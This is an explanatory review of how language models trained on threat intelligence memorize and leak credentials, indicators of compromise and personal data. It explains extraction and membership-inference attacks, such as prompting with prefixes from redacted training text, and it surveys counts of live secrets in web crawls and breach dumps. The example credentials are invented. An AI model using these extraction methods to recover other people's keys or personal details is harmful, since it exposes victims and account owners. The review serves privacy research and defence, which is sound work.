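# Memorization of credentials and indicators of compromise by models trained on threat intelligence

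## What is in a threat intelligence corpus, and how can one tell that a model has memorized it?

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers, their tools and their methods, which organisations collect and share so that others can defend themselves. It circulates as written reports, machine-readable lists of suspicious addresses and files, and raw material from real intrusions. Security teams now train language models on it for tasks such as summarising vulnerability reports or mapping an attacker's behaviour to a known pattern. *CTIGuardian* (2025), a study of privacy leaks from such models, describes a plausible arrangement in which several organisations pool their threat reports, logs and vulnerability data to train a single shared model.

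A language model can memorize specific strings from its training text that it could not have guessed from general patterns. Getting the model to output such a string is called extraction. Memorized strings from ordinary web text are often famous quotations or passages from popular books. Threat intelligence contains passwords, access keys and maps of other people's networks, and when organisations pool their data, the person querying the model may work for a different organisation from the password's owner.

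### What the sources hold

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts threat information into indicators, descriptions of attackers' behaviour, security alerts, written intelligence reports and recommended tool settings. People who build training sets use a wider range of material, some of which comes from criminals. The examples below are invented, and none of the addresses leads to a real machine on the public internet.

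| Source | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report | A prose account of an attack or of the group behind it | "The loader contacts update-check[.]example at 203[.]0[.]113[.]5 over port 443, then deletes itself." |
| Indicator feed | A machine-readable list of attackers' traces | 198.51.100.23, botnet controller, first seen 2 March |
| Scan record | A scanner's findings about one machine on an organisation's own network | payroll-db.corp.example, 10.20.4.17, Windows Server 2019, critical patch missing |
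| Breach dump | A file of accounts, passwords or documents that someone stole from an organisation and circulated | j.doe@shop.example : BlueKettle47 |
| Infostealer log | The passwords, cookies and files that malware copied from one infected computer | PC name RECEPTION-2; visited bank.example; saved login j.doe / BlueKettle47; file "passport scan.pdf" |
| Malware sample | The malicious program itself, or its source code | A script that uploads files to 192.0.2.44 with the built-in key "EXAMPLE-91f0" |

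The square brackets in the first row break up a dangerous address so that nobody can click on it. Analysts call this defanging.

Vulnerability scan records can be sensitive even though they usually contain no passwords. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, started from 70,951 scan records from the incident response team of Brazil's national research and education network. The records list machine names, internet and hardware addresses, operating systems and the flaws that the scanner found. Together they map the inside of academic and federal networks, which would help an attacker choose which machine to try first. Kapelinski and Kreutz concluded that sharing the records would break Brazilian data protection law, so they built a synthetic replica.

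An infostealer log holds detailed information about one person, whereas a breach dump usually has a line or two on each of many people. *Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of the lures that get victims to install infostealers, used 53,896 anonymized logs from the summer of 2025. The logs included details of the victim's machine, captured browser history and a list of the files on the machine. Malware samples are the least likely of the six kinds of data to contain sensitive information. Johnson and colleagues think it is unlikely to appear there, except in malware that an attacker has aimed at a particular target.

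### Strings meant to spread and strings that must not

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash, that defenders share so that others can detect the same attacker. A file hash is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common formula for computing one, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes how indicators spread through emails, blog posts, technical reports and automated feeds. It notes that a single indicator may protect thousands of organisations. Senders can limit sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from "clear" (share with anyone) to "red" (share with nobody outside the original exchange).

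A credential, or secret, is a string that grants access, such as a password, an API key by which one program identifies itself to another, a session token or a private key. It protects its owner only while almost nobody else has it. Victims' details also need to stay private. In the NIST handbook, Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to share the addresses of an attacker's command servers but mask those of the machines under attack. They warn that recorded network traffic and application logs may contain login credentials, and recommend removing whatever the analysis does not need.

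Training sets are hard to clean because indicators of compromise can look the same as sensitive data. The address 198.51.100.23 could be a criminal's server or a hospital's mail gateway. Sixty-four hexadecimal characters could be the hash of a virus or an encryption key. Only the surrounding text can distinguish them, and a raw log may have none. A cleaning rule that considers only a string's format will either remove the indicators, which are a large part of the reason for using the corpus, or leave the keys in.

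Memorized indicators are not necessarily useful. Paine points out that an attacker can evade detection by hash just by recompiling the program, and that defenders should drop an indicator at the end of its useful life because a stale one raises false alarms. A feed's operator can remove an address immediately, but a model that has memorized it keeps it until the model is retrained, and perhaps after that.

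### How training stores a string

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, to make the token that came next in the training text more probable.

Developers train language models in stages. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, that in pretraining a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents, mostly public web pages and books. Continued pretraining does the same with documents from one field, such as several years of security reports. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, often pairs of a question and the desired answer, such as a scan record and the severity an analyst gave it.

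Learning to expect "server" after "the malware contacts its command" helps a model predict thousands of other documents. But no rule of language predicts the fortieth character of a file hash from the first thirty-nine, so an adjustment that makes the right character more probable has to be specific to that hash. If training makes this adjustment often enough, the model learns to predict each character from the ones before it, and the hash is stored in its weights.

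Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated memorization in a small experiment in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a US social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a network too small to memorize the whole text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network supplied the rest. They had stopped training when the model did best on unseen text, so overtraining did not explain the result, and standard remedies for overtraining did not prevent it. Only differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training, removed the effect, and it somewhat reduced the model's accuracy.

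### Completion, canaries and membership

The most direct test is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Researchers conventionally take 100 consecutive tokens, supply the first 50 as a prefix and check whether the model's output exactly matches the other 50, a practice that *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) traces through several earlier studies. They often use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so the result is either a match or not. An exact match on a long passage is strong evidence of memorization, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it, since one wrong token spoils the match and the passage may have been the second most probable continuation.

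Carlini and colleagues introduced a more sensitive test in *The Secret Sharer*. They planted a canary, an artificial secret with random content, in the training data. After training, they sorted the canary and other strings of the same format, which were not in the training data, from most to least probable under the model. The canary's position in that list is its rank. In one run, the canary was a random nine-digit number, and it ranked first out of a billion candidates. The next most probable candidates differed from it by a digit or so. Greedy decoding would still have missed the canary, because the most probable first digit after the prompt was 0 and the canary began with 2.

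Exposure turns the rank into a score in bits. For a canary *c* and a set *V* of variants that the model never saw:

Exp(*c*) = log₂(|*V*| + 1) − log₂(rank(*c*))

Kapelinski and Kreutz use 100 variants for each canary. If the canary is an IP address, the variants are other addresses with the same first three numbers. Including the canary, there are 101 strings, and the scores are as follows.

| Rank among 101 | Calculation | Exposure |
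|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.66 − 0 | 6.66 bits (the maximum) |
| 2 | 6.66 − 1 | 5.66 bits |
| 10 | 6.66 − 3.32 | 3.34 bits |
| 51 (the median) | 6.66 − 5.67 | about 1.0 bit |
| 101 | 6.66 − 6.66 | 0 bits |

The score falls by one bit each time the rank doubles. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank from 1 to 101 is equally likely, and half the time the score will be about 1 bit or less. The average score under pure chance is higher, about 1.4 bits, because a few lucky ranks score far above 1 bit, up to 6.66, while no score can fall below zero. Kapelinski and Kreutz give the chance floor as about 1 bit, but the figures they report are averages over canaries and should be compared with 1.4. An average of 1.3, for example, is about what a model with no memory of the canaries would be expected to produce.

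The top of the scale needs care too. A score of 6.66 bits means that the canary beat 100 neighbours. When the neighbours share the first three numbers of an address, the score concerns the last number only, and it doesn't show that a stranger could recover the whole string. For that, exposure has to reach roughly the full uncertainty of the secret. A random nine-digit number has about 30 bits of it, and in *The Secret Sharer* extraction of such numbers always worked above an exposure of 33 and never below 31. (Scores above 30 are possible there because Carlini and colleagues estimated the rank from a fitted curve.)

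They also looked for secrets that nobody had planted, in the emails of the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published. They trained separate models on the mail of individual employees who had sent a social security or credit card number, and list ten such numbers. They extracted three in full, including a social security number with an exposure of 32. They did not extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36, because its sixteen digits allow up to 53 bits of uncertainty, while the nine digits of a social security number allow only 30. Exposure scores for different kinds of secret are therefore not directly comparable.

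Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data, and it does not require planting records there. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game in which a referee trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the player a record from the training set or a fresh one. The player may query the model and has to tell which kind of record it is. The simplest strategy is to answer "member" whenever the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicted the record, is low. On an image classifier this strategy was right 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

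For that reason they want attacks judged by how many true members are identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less. An attack that exposes one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that does slightly better than chance on everyone, but too slightly to be useful. Security people will rightly find the first far more worrying. If a model was trained on a collection of infostealer logs, confidently identifying a person's record as part of that collection would reveal that their computer had been infected, even if the model never output a password. Hartmann and colleagues note that successful membership inference implies the model has memorized something about the record, but doesn't show what.

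### The guessing baseline

If a model completes "the malware sends its data over plain HTTP on port" with "80", that is not evidence of memorization, because 80 is the standard port for HTTP. Any claim of memorization needs an estimate of how often the model would be right without having seen the string in training.

For random strings, the chance of a correct guess is easy to calculate. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, so the chance of guessing a given one is about one in 10⁷⁷. If a model outputs a complete, real hash that was not in the prompt, it almost certainly saw that hash in training, though not necessarily in the threat reports. The hash of an empty file, for example, appears all over the web, and the model could have learned it in pretraining. Giving the same prompt to the model before fine-tuning would distinguish the two sources. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities,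 but if the prompt contains the first three numbers, only 8 bits remain and one guess in 256 succeeds. A port number has 16 bits, but a common one such as 80 is easy to guess. Passwords range from machine-generated keys that nobody could guess to a season followed by a year. A study that counts all of these together as "indicators recovered" or "secrets recovered" will mix memorization with guesswork in unknown proportions.

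For prose, researchers cannot calculate how likely a model is to produce a passage it has not memorized, so they have to estimate it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) divides the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after many unrelated prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by", but also after many other openings, so its ratio is low. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would have labelled memorized were merely common by this measure. The researchers checked the ratio against retrained models, a more rigorous method, on only 50 examples and found a correlation of 0.71, so the exact percentages may change with a better metric.

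In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compare training text with matched text that the model can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from afterwards. Given a 50-token prefix, the model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages. The false-positive rate, calibrated on the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction would be expected without memorization. For 50-token continuations, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, and even those false positives came from a single passage that they traced to contamination. Short matches in prose are therefore weaker evidence of memorization than long ones, which are rarer but nearly always real. A 10-token match on a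 random key is stronger evidence than one in prose because the key's tokens are harder to predict, and length matters only as a proxy for that difficulty.

Cooper and colleagues' method is closely related to canary exposure. It scores a candidate by the fraction of the line-up, candidate included, that does at least as well as the candidate. With 100 variants plus the candidate, that fraction is the rank divided by 101, and exposure is its negative base-2 logarithm. The maximum exposure of 6.66 bits therefore corresponds to a false-positive rate of one in 101. A single canary could reach that maximum by luck, but Kapelinski and Kreutz plant 20 canaries and repeat each training run three times, so a high average is unlikely to be due to luck.

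For threat reports, the natural control is a later report from the same publisher, in the same format, with indicators that did not exist when training ended. Researchers would need to check it for old addresses, because new reports repeat them, much as Cooper and colleagues found that new books quote old ones (a recent *Hunger Games* novel quotes Poe's "The Raven" at length).

A model can memorize more text than anyone could realistically extract from it. In a matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. Some of the remainder would take longer than the age of the universe to turn up by sampling. For a company worried about a leaked key, the extractable share indicates the current risk, and the memorized share indicates the risk if someone finds a better way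 to search.

### What makes a string stick

*FictionalQA* (2025) calls repetition the most widely corroborated driver of memorization in the literature, and it is the reason developers remove duplicates before training. In *The Secret Sharer*, a translation model that had seen a canary once rated it a thousand times more likely than chance, and after four insertions had memorized it completely. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect under controlled conditions by pretraining models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text, with passages, invented biographies and other material inserted between 0 and 256 times. After only 16 copies, an attacker who had most of a person's biography could infer the missing details from an 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. Memorization was weaker when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion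 tokens than among 100 billion.

Larger models memorize more. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites 2021 work that found memorization grows with the logarithm of model size. In the Hubble experiments, the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models to reach the same level of memorization.

How much memorized text can be extracted from a model depends partly on the length of the prefix. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found in three models that lengthening the prefix from 32 to 64 and then 128 tokens steadily raised the probability of the memorized continuation and reduced the effect of text placed before the prefix. An attacker who already has half of a leaked document is thus much more likely to extract the rest than one who knows only the victim's name.

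More training on the same data also raises the risk. Carlini and colleagues measured an exposure of 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's experiments on scan records, cutting a run from about 2,400 weight updates to about 300, with every other setting fixed, lowered exposure substantially in all four models. Timing matters too. When Wei and colleagues inserted material only in the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model did not retain it. More could be extracted when they inserted it only in the last quarter than when they spread it over the whole run.

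Fine-tuning on threat intelligence seems to favor memorization on nearly all of these counts. The corpus is small, the model usually passes over it several times, it comes last in training, and the same indicator may appear in several vendors' reports. Wei and colleagues studied pretraining, so applying their results to fine-tuning is an inference, though a natural one.

None of the drivers predicts well which particular string a model will output. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a piece of personal data appeared in the fine-tuning set explained less than 24% of the variation in whether the model memorized and revealed it. Wei and colleagues found that email addresses and long random identifiers behaved differently from other personal details, so a model could retain one fact from a biography and lose the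 next. Counting copies is a reasonable way to estimate the risk for a whole corpus, but it is unreliable for deciding that a particular password in it is safe.

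## How many working secrets and personal details do these sources hold?

Counts of the secrets in a source can differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on whether they include every string in the right format or only secrets that work. Scanning software looks for the format, and most of the strings it finds are useless. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million popular websites, as they stood in September 2025, for keys to 14 services such as Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe. The scanner flagged about 2 million candidates. The researchers tested each one with a harmless request to the service, and only 1,748 (0.09%) worked.

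Nearly all the false alarms came from the scanner's rule for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The rule accepted any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, a format that websites also use for session identifiers and file fingerprints. It flagged 1.9 million strings, of which 119 were working keys. It would also flag every SHA-1 file hash in an indicator feed, because those hashes have the same format. For services with more distinctive key formats, most of the candidates that failed were real keys that their owners had since cancelled. Among the candidates for Stripe, one of these services, 42% still worked.

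### Web crawls

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use for pretraining. Truffle Security, which makes the scanner that Demir and colleagues used, ran it over the whole December 2024 edition, 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports 11,908 live secrets, meaning that the scanner logged in successfully with each one. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand. Of these secrets, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key to a service that rates neighbourhoods for walkability appeared 57,029 times. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so the average secret in this archive is more exposed than the count of distinct secrets suggests.

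The title refers to the training data of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because Leon argued that DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl, the archive he scanned. He had no access to any company's own training set. Developers usually filter the archive heavily and keep only the readable text of each page, which removes most of the code where these keys are found. The most common type, nearly 1,500 keys to the mailing-list service Mailchimp, were in web forms and scripts. Nobody knows how many of the 11,908 reached a model.

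Demir and colleagues criticise the scan for missing keys that a page loads only when a browser runs its scripts. Most exposures in their own study were of this kind, with 84% in JavaScript files and only 5% in the page as first delivered. They also criticise the scan for counting harmless keys that companies publish on purpose.

A harmless key can become dangerous later. For over a decade Google told developers that they could safely publish the keys that put a Google map on a website, so someone cleaning a training set in 2022 would have had good reason to leave these keys in. Then Google launched an interface to its Gemini models that accepted the same keys. If a company switched Gemini on for a project, anyone who copied the old map key from its website could read files the company had uploaded to Gemini. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, counted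 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl. Google began blocking them after Truffle Security reported the problem.

Live secrets in an old archive expire slowly. Demir and colleagues traced their 1,748 keys through earlier snapshots of the same websites and found that they had been public for 12 months on average, and in one case for 60. Within two weeks of emailing the owners, they found that half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Deleting a key from a page leaves the copies in archives and training sets, and only cancelling the key makes those copies useless.

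The number of live keys is also a poor measure of the possible damage, because some keys can give access to far more than others. The 119 GitHub keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private, and a single key accounted for 3,496. An Amazon key belonged to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system.

### Services that scan files and links

VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that analyzes suspicious files people upload and lets paying customers search them. In January 2022 the security company SafeBreach searched it for files of data stolen by infostealers. According to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Hacking Offers a Supercharged Version of Google Hacking*, SafeBreach collected more than a million credentials in a few days with a €600 licence. One folder held the data of 1,000 victims, including 44,000 Gmail passwords.

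Victims' passwords can reach VirusTotal through ordinary file uploads. In *VirusTotal Hacking*, Tomer Bar of SafeBreach told Help Net Security that criminals may upload files to advertise their wares or by mistake, that researchers and hosting companies upload them without realising what is inside, and that some companies' systems send every new file automatically. A team that downloads malware samples in bulk from such a service for training may therefore also get the victims' passwords.

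Many of those passwords are probably old. Mertens (2022), in *Credentials Leaks on VirusTotal*, counted 2.71 million credentials, 2.16 million of them distinct, in seven files from a single day in March 2022. He warned that such files often repackage old leaks and that most of the passwords probably no longer work. The names of three Istanbul football clubs made up 2.7% of the passwords, and a model could guess those without having memorized the files.

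Links can also be credentials. A password-reset link or a link to a shared document often works for whoever has it. Companies use software that sends the links in incoming email to a scanning service to check for malware, and several of these services publish every link they scan. A passenger's boarding pass can become public this way within minutes of the airline sending it. In 2022, the security firm Positive Security found links on one such service, urlscan.io, that revealed API tokens and private GitHub pages.

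In *The Silent Spill*, a later and larger study, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected 6,094,475 links between January and April 2025 from urlscan.io, VirusTotal, another malware-analysis service, a web archive and sites where people paste text. They discarded links with no sign of sensitive content, opened the rest in a browser and searched the pages for terms such as "session token" and "invoice number". This left 12,331 potential exposures, of which 5,343 involved login tokens. They checked 30 of these by hand and found 3 false alarms. Because the sample was so small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, which would leave about 3,950 real cases.

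The most serious finds were much rarer. They included 83 API keys, 26 live password-reset links and 7 pages showing full backup codes for two-factor login. For ethical reasons, Ramadan and colleagues did not try any of them, so "live" means only that the page still opened. When they revisited 2,000 flagged links after 75 days, 38% still opened.

In *LEAKYLINKS*, Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues looked for private personal information rather than tokens. They collected 2,286,501 links from the public feeds of six scanning services between 10 October and 1 November 2025. After removing malicious links and bare website addresses, they visited the remaining 333,000 or so almost as soon as they appeared. They then used an image-reading language model on their own servers to classify screenshots of pages that might require authorisation. The model flagged 4,417 pages as containing private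 personal information, and a manual check of 300 found 291 correct. They also checked pages the model had classified as harmless and, from the few errors there, estimated a true total of about 5,500.

About a third of the flagged pages were for managing email subscriptions, where the only private detail may be an email address. Others were far worse, such as an electronic visa application that showed the traveller's passport details and still had working buttons for editing them.

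In both studies, about 0.2% of the collected links were flagged, but the match is a coincidence because the samples differed. Ramadan and colleagues searched for links to websites that handle payments, logins and documents, while Mustafa and colleagues took whole feeds, in which 84% of the links were bare website addresses. For a training set, it matters whether the developer keeps the link or the page behind it. Tokens are often in the link itself, so a plain list of scanned links can contain working logins. Mustafa and colleagues left out services that list mostly malicious links, so their figures are weak evidence about a curated feed of phishing sites.

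### Logins inside malware

An infostealer has to send out stolen data without help from its operator, so its author usually builds in the destination and login credentials. Malware that emails the data needs a mailbox password, and malware that uploads it needs a server address and an account. Security Affairs described a backdoor called SYSCON that logs in to its file server with credentials from its own configuration file. Other malware sends the data through the messaging app Telegram, where it can control an automated account, or bot, with a single token. NVISO's *The Detection & Response Chronicles* (2025) attributes Telegram's popularity with malware authors to its reliability, anonymity and ease of use.

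Recent counts for Telegram cover malware that uses it, not working tokens. abuse.ch's *MalwareBazaar Database*, a public collection of malware samples, lists 3,588 sightings of files that matched a rule for Telegram's bot interface between September 2024 and March 2026. Some of these files may contain no token, and some tokens will no longer work. *Weaponizing Telegram Bots*, from the email security company Cofense, reports that 3.8% of the malware campaigns in the company's own reports from the start of 2024 to mid-2025 used Telegram as a control channel. Hard-coded bot tokens are therefore numerous, but most of the campaigns Cofense reported did not rely on them.

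These secrets belong to criminals, and defenders often want to share them. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a bot token in a sample's configuration file and used it to trace the people behind two malware operations, as SC Media reported in *Hackers leak their own operations through exposed Telegram Bot API tokens*. But a login to an attacker's server may also give access to the stolen data stored there. SafeBreach pointed out that other criminals could find some malware's server logins and collect the victims' passwords. The NIST handbook's view that malware rarely contains sensitive information is reasonable for the text of a sample alone, but less so when the sample contains a working login to a server that holds stolen data.

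### Breach dumps and infostealer logs

The best figures on stolen passwords come from Have I Been Pwned, a service for checking whether an email address has appeared in a leak. Its founder, Troy Hunt, receives large collections from researchers and police and compares them with what the service already holds. Some of these collections are infostealer logs, and others are credential-stuffing lists, which criminals compile from older breaches and try on other websites because people reuse passwords.

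News reports in June 2025 announced a leak of 16 billion passwords. Hunt obtained about 17% of the data, or 2.7 billion rows, and describes it in *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")*. The rows contained 325 million distinct combinations of website, email address and password, from 109 million email addresses. His database already held 96% of those addresses and 96% of the passwords. The leak was a bundle of infostealer logs that had been circulating for some time.

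The table shows how much the larger collections of 2025 repeated older data. The last two came from one dataset of 23 billion rows that the threat intelligence firm Synthient gathered from forums, Telegram and other places where criminals publish.

| Collection | Size | Distinct email addresses | Already in Have I Been Pwned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIEN TXTBASE, infostealer logs | 23 billion rows | 284 million | 45% of passwords |
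| "16 billion" leak, the part Hunt received | 2.7 billion rows | 109 million | 96% of addresses, 96% of passwords |
| Synthient, infostealer logs | Part of 23 billion rows | 183 million | 91% of addresses |
| Synthient, credential-stuffing lists | Part of 23 billion rows | 1.96 billion | 52% of passwords |

Hunt reported that even the collection with the least overlap had 199 million passwords that the service already held, alongside 244 million new ones. This duplication matters for memorization. The part of the "16 billion" leak that Hunt analysed had about eight rows for every distinct combination. A developer who merges several of these collections could easily reach, for many people, the 16 copies that were enough in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

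A password that is new to Hunt's service may not be in use. In *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed*, Hunt describes asking a handful of subscribers about the passwords listed next to their addresses in the credential-stuffing data. Several had last used theirs about ten years earlier. Two still used theirs on some accounts, and neither of those passwords had been in the service's database before. Hunt didn't recognise most of the passwords next to his own old address, and one was an IP address.

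This is weak evidence about how many of the passwords work, and better evidence would be hard to get. Truffle Security could test API keys at scale because many services offer a harmless way to check them, but testing a stolen email password means logging in to a stranger's account. Hunt refuses to do that, so he asks owners or checks whether a website recognises the email address. The share of working passwords in breach dumps is therefore unknown, while there are fairly good estimates for API keys on the web.

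New collections of stolen credentials keep appearing. Have I Been Pwned's *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026) lists 56 million addresses and 124 million distinct passwords. Alger's *630M Passwords Stolen, FBI Reveals* (2025) describes 630 million credentials that the FBI found on one suspect's devices. In November 2026 Europol supplied Have I Been Pwned with 180,000 email addresses and 893,000 passwords from computers infected with a single program (*CastleRAT Data Breach*). The same month, Arntz's *Two exposed databases held over 3.5 billion records* (2026) described exposed data including stolen passwords, children's school records and session cookies, which can let someone into an account without the password. Hunt's arithmetic suggests that the 3.5 billion records concern far fewer people.

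None of these counts shows that anyone trained a language model on the data. Threat intelligence companies hold such data in bulk, though, and some use language models to process it. *Tracking What Works* obtained its infostealer logs from one such company, Flare, and used a language model to work out from each log what had tricked the victim into installing the malware. The model read the logs as input, which does not change its weights.

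### Personal details

Some leaked personal details, such as a date of birth, can't be changed the way a password can. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) compared active WhatsApp accounts with a leak of over 500 million Facebook users' details. The leak became public in 2021, and its data was more than six years old at the time of the comparison. In Egypt, Italy and Saudi Arabia, around 40% of active WhatsApp numbers were in the leak. Almost every entry also gave the person's name and gender, so a model that had memorized one could still connect a working phone number to a name.

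Criminals sell much more detailed records. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) reproduces a conversation between a bot and a forum seller who claimed to have stolen about 30,000 records from a company that helps Americans repair their credit. For $5 each, he offered names, home addresses, birth dates, social security numbers and scanned documents. His post describes the records without including any, so a corpus of forum posts is probably much less sensitive than the files they advertise. Some sellers do publish samples, though. SafeBreach found a market that gave away 1,000 victims' data.

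Threat reports contain far fewer personal details, and none of the studies above counted them. Reports may name a person whose account the attackers took over, or identify a suspected attacker by online alias or real name. They also print email addresses as indicators, such as those used to send phishing messages or register malicious domains. An address may belong to the attacker or to an innocent person whose mailbox the attacker hijacked. A report can also name the wrong suspect, and a model trained on it may repeat the accusation after the publisher has corrected it.

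## Do models fine-tuned on threat reports give back the indicators in them?

*CTIGuardian*, which a team at Macquarie University in Australia published in December 2025, appears to be the only study that has tried to extract indicators from language models trained on threat reports. The models output strings from their training sets, including about 12% of the IP addresses in one set and about 22% of its domain names. It is unclear how many of these strings the models had memorized from the reports, because the team did not check how often a model without that training would output them.

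### The experiment

The team built the first training set from APTnotes, a public collection of reports on advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that break into chosen organisations and stay there. They used GPT-4 to extract the features of the vulnerabilities that the attackers had exploited. These were then matched to entries in CVE, a public catalogue that numbers individual software flaws, and CWE, a public catalogue of general types of flaw. Because the collection was small, the team added automatically altered copies of the records, bringing the total to 5,093 questions and answers.

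The second is an existing set of 12,945 sentences from threat reports, each labelled with a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

They started from Llama-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained it for five passes on a public copy of the CVE database to teach it the field's vocabulary. They then fine-tuned one copy of the resulting model on each set for 14 passes.

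The attacker in the experiment can query the model and has a redacted copy of its training text. This could happen if an organisation published redacted reports and trained its model on the originals. The team used standard software to remove the sensitive strings from the training text, then gave the model fragments of the remaining text to continue for up to 256 tokens each. They searched the output for five kinds of string and calculated the share of such strings in the training set that the output reproduced exactly.

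| Kind of string | Model trained on attack-group records | Model trained on technique sentences |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 12.15% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 12.90% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.92% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% | 18.46% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 20.43% |

One published output continues a fragment about a flaw that attackers exploited in March 2014. The model produced a paragraph about the attackers' servers, with the names and email address used to register them. It also identified the flaw as CVE-2010-2883 in Microsoft Office, but that number belongs to a flaw in Adobe Reader. The leakage rate counts any real address in such a paragraph, even if the sentences around it are false.

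### Guesses and small counts

The highest rates in the first column are the weakest evidence of memorization. For the attack-group model, the port leakage rate was 19.23% without a filter, and 7.69% and 1.92% with two versions of a filter. These rates match 10, 4 and 1 out of 52, so the training set probably contained about 52 different port numbers, and the unfiltered model output ten of them. A network administrator asked to name ten ports would probably list 80 and 443 for web traffic, 25 for email and 22 for remote login, and might score as well without having read the reports.

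The team attributes the high rates for ports and versions to repetition, since port 80 and common software versions appear in many records. But a model is also likely to output a common port without having been trained on the reports. Both models may also have learned software versions from the CVE database, which they trained on first and which lists the affected versions of each product.

IP addresses are much harder to guess. The first set's rate is consistent with 13 matches out of 96, and 100,000 random guesses would have only about a 0.2% chance of matching even one of 96 given addresses. Some addresses are easier to guess because they appear everywhere, such as those beginning 192.168, which home and office networks use internally. One of the published outputs contains the start of such an address. A few of these among the 13 would lower the rate noticeably, but they are unlikely to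 explain all of it. Domain names fall in between, since a report may mention gmail.com as well as the domain of a criminal's server.

The counts are also too small to rank the categories. The email rate in the first column matches 3 out of 22, so the underlying rate could be from about 5% to 33%. Domain names leaked most in the second column, which does not fit the explanation that common ports and versions are the easiest to extract.

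The team's counting method inflates the rates further, because a string counts as a leak if it appears anywhere in the training set, even if it has nothing to do with the prefix. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), by a group at the Technical University of Munich, shows how misleading this can be. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on German hospital letters and tried to extract the names in them. With the most productive prompt, the fine-tuned model output 17,725 distinct names that appeared somewhere in the letters. The original model, which had never been trained on the letters, output 17,282. When the researchers counted only the correct name for each prefix, each model got two. Names are far easier to guess than IP addresses, so the effect on the Macquarie team's address figures should be smaller.

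### Which training did the strings come from?

A model that has clearly memorized an IP address may have done so before fine-tuning. The reports in APTnotes were public, and Meta trained Llama 2 on a large amount of public text. Meta has not published that training set, so outsiders can't check whether it included the reports. The simplest control would be to give the same prefixes to the model before fine-tuning. The Macquarie team fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B without first training it on the CVE database, but they compared only its usefulness.

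The Munich group ran this control for several kinds of personal data. On synthetic financial documents, the model correctly completed 9,589 personal strings before fine-tuning and 10,473 afterwards, so looking only at the second number would overstate the effect of fine-tuning about twelvefold. The researchers take the high baseline as a sign that the model was drawing on what it had learned in pretraining.

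On the real hospital letters, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct completions from 2,148 to 1,378, mostly because correct post codes fell from 775 to 30. The original model was good at producing plausible post codes, and the fine-tuned one had learned to write in a different style. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on names. When the researchers also supplied each name's first letter, the original model completed 25, while five separately fine-tuned copies completed between 29 and 91.

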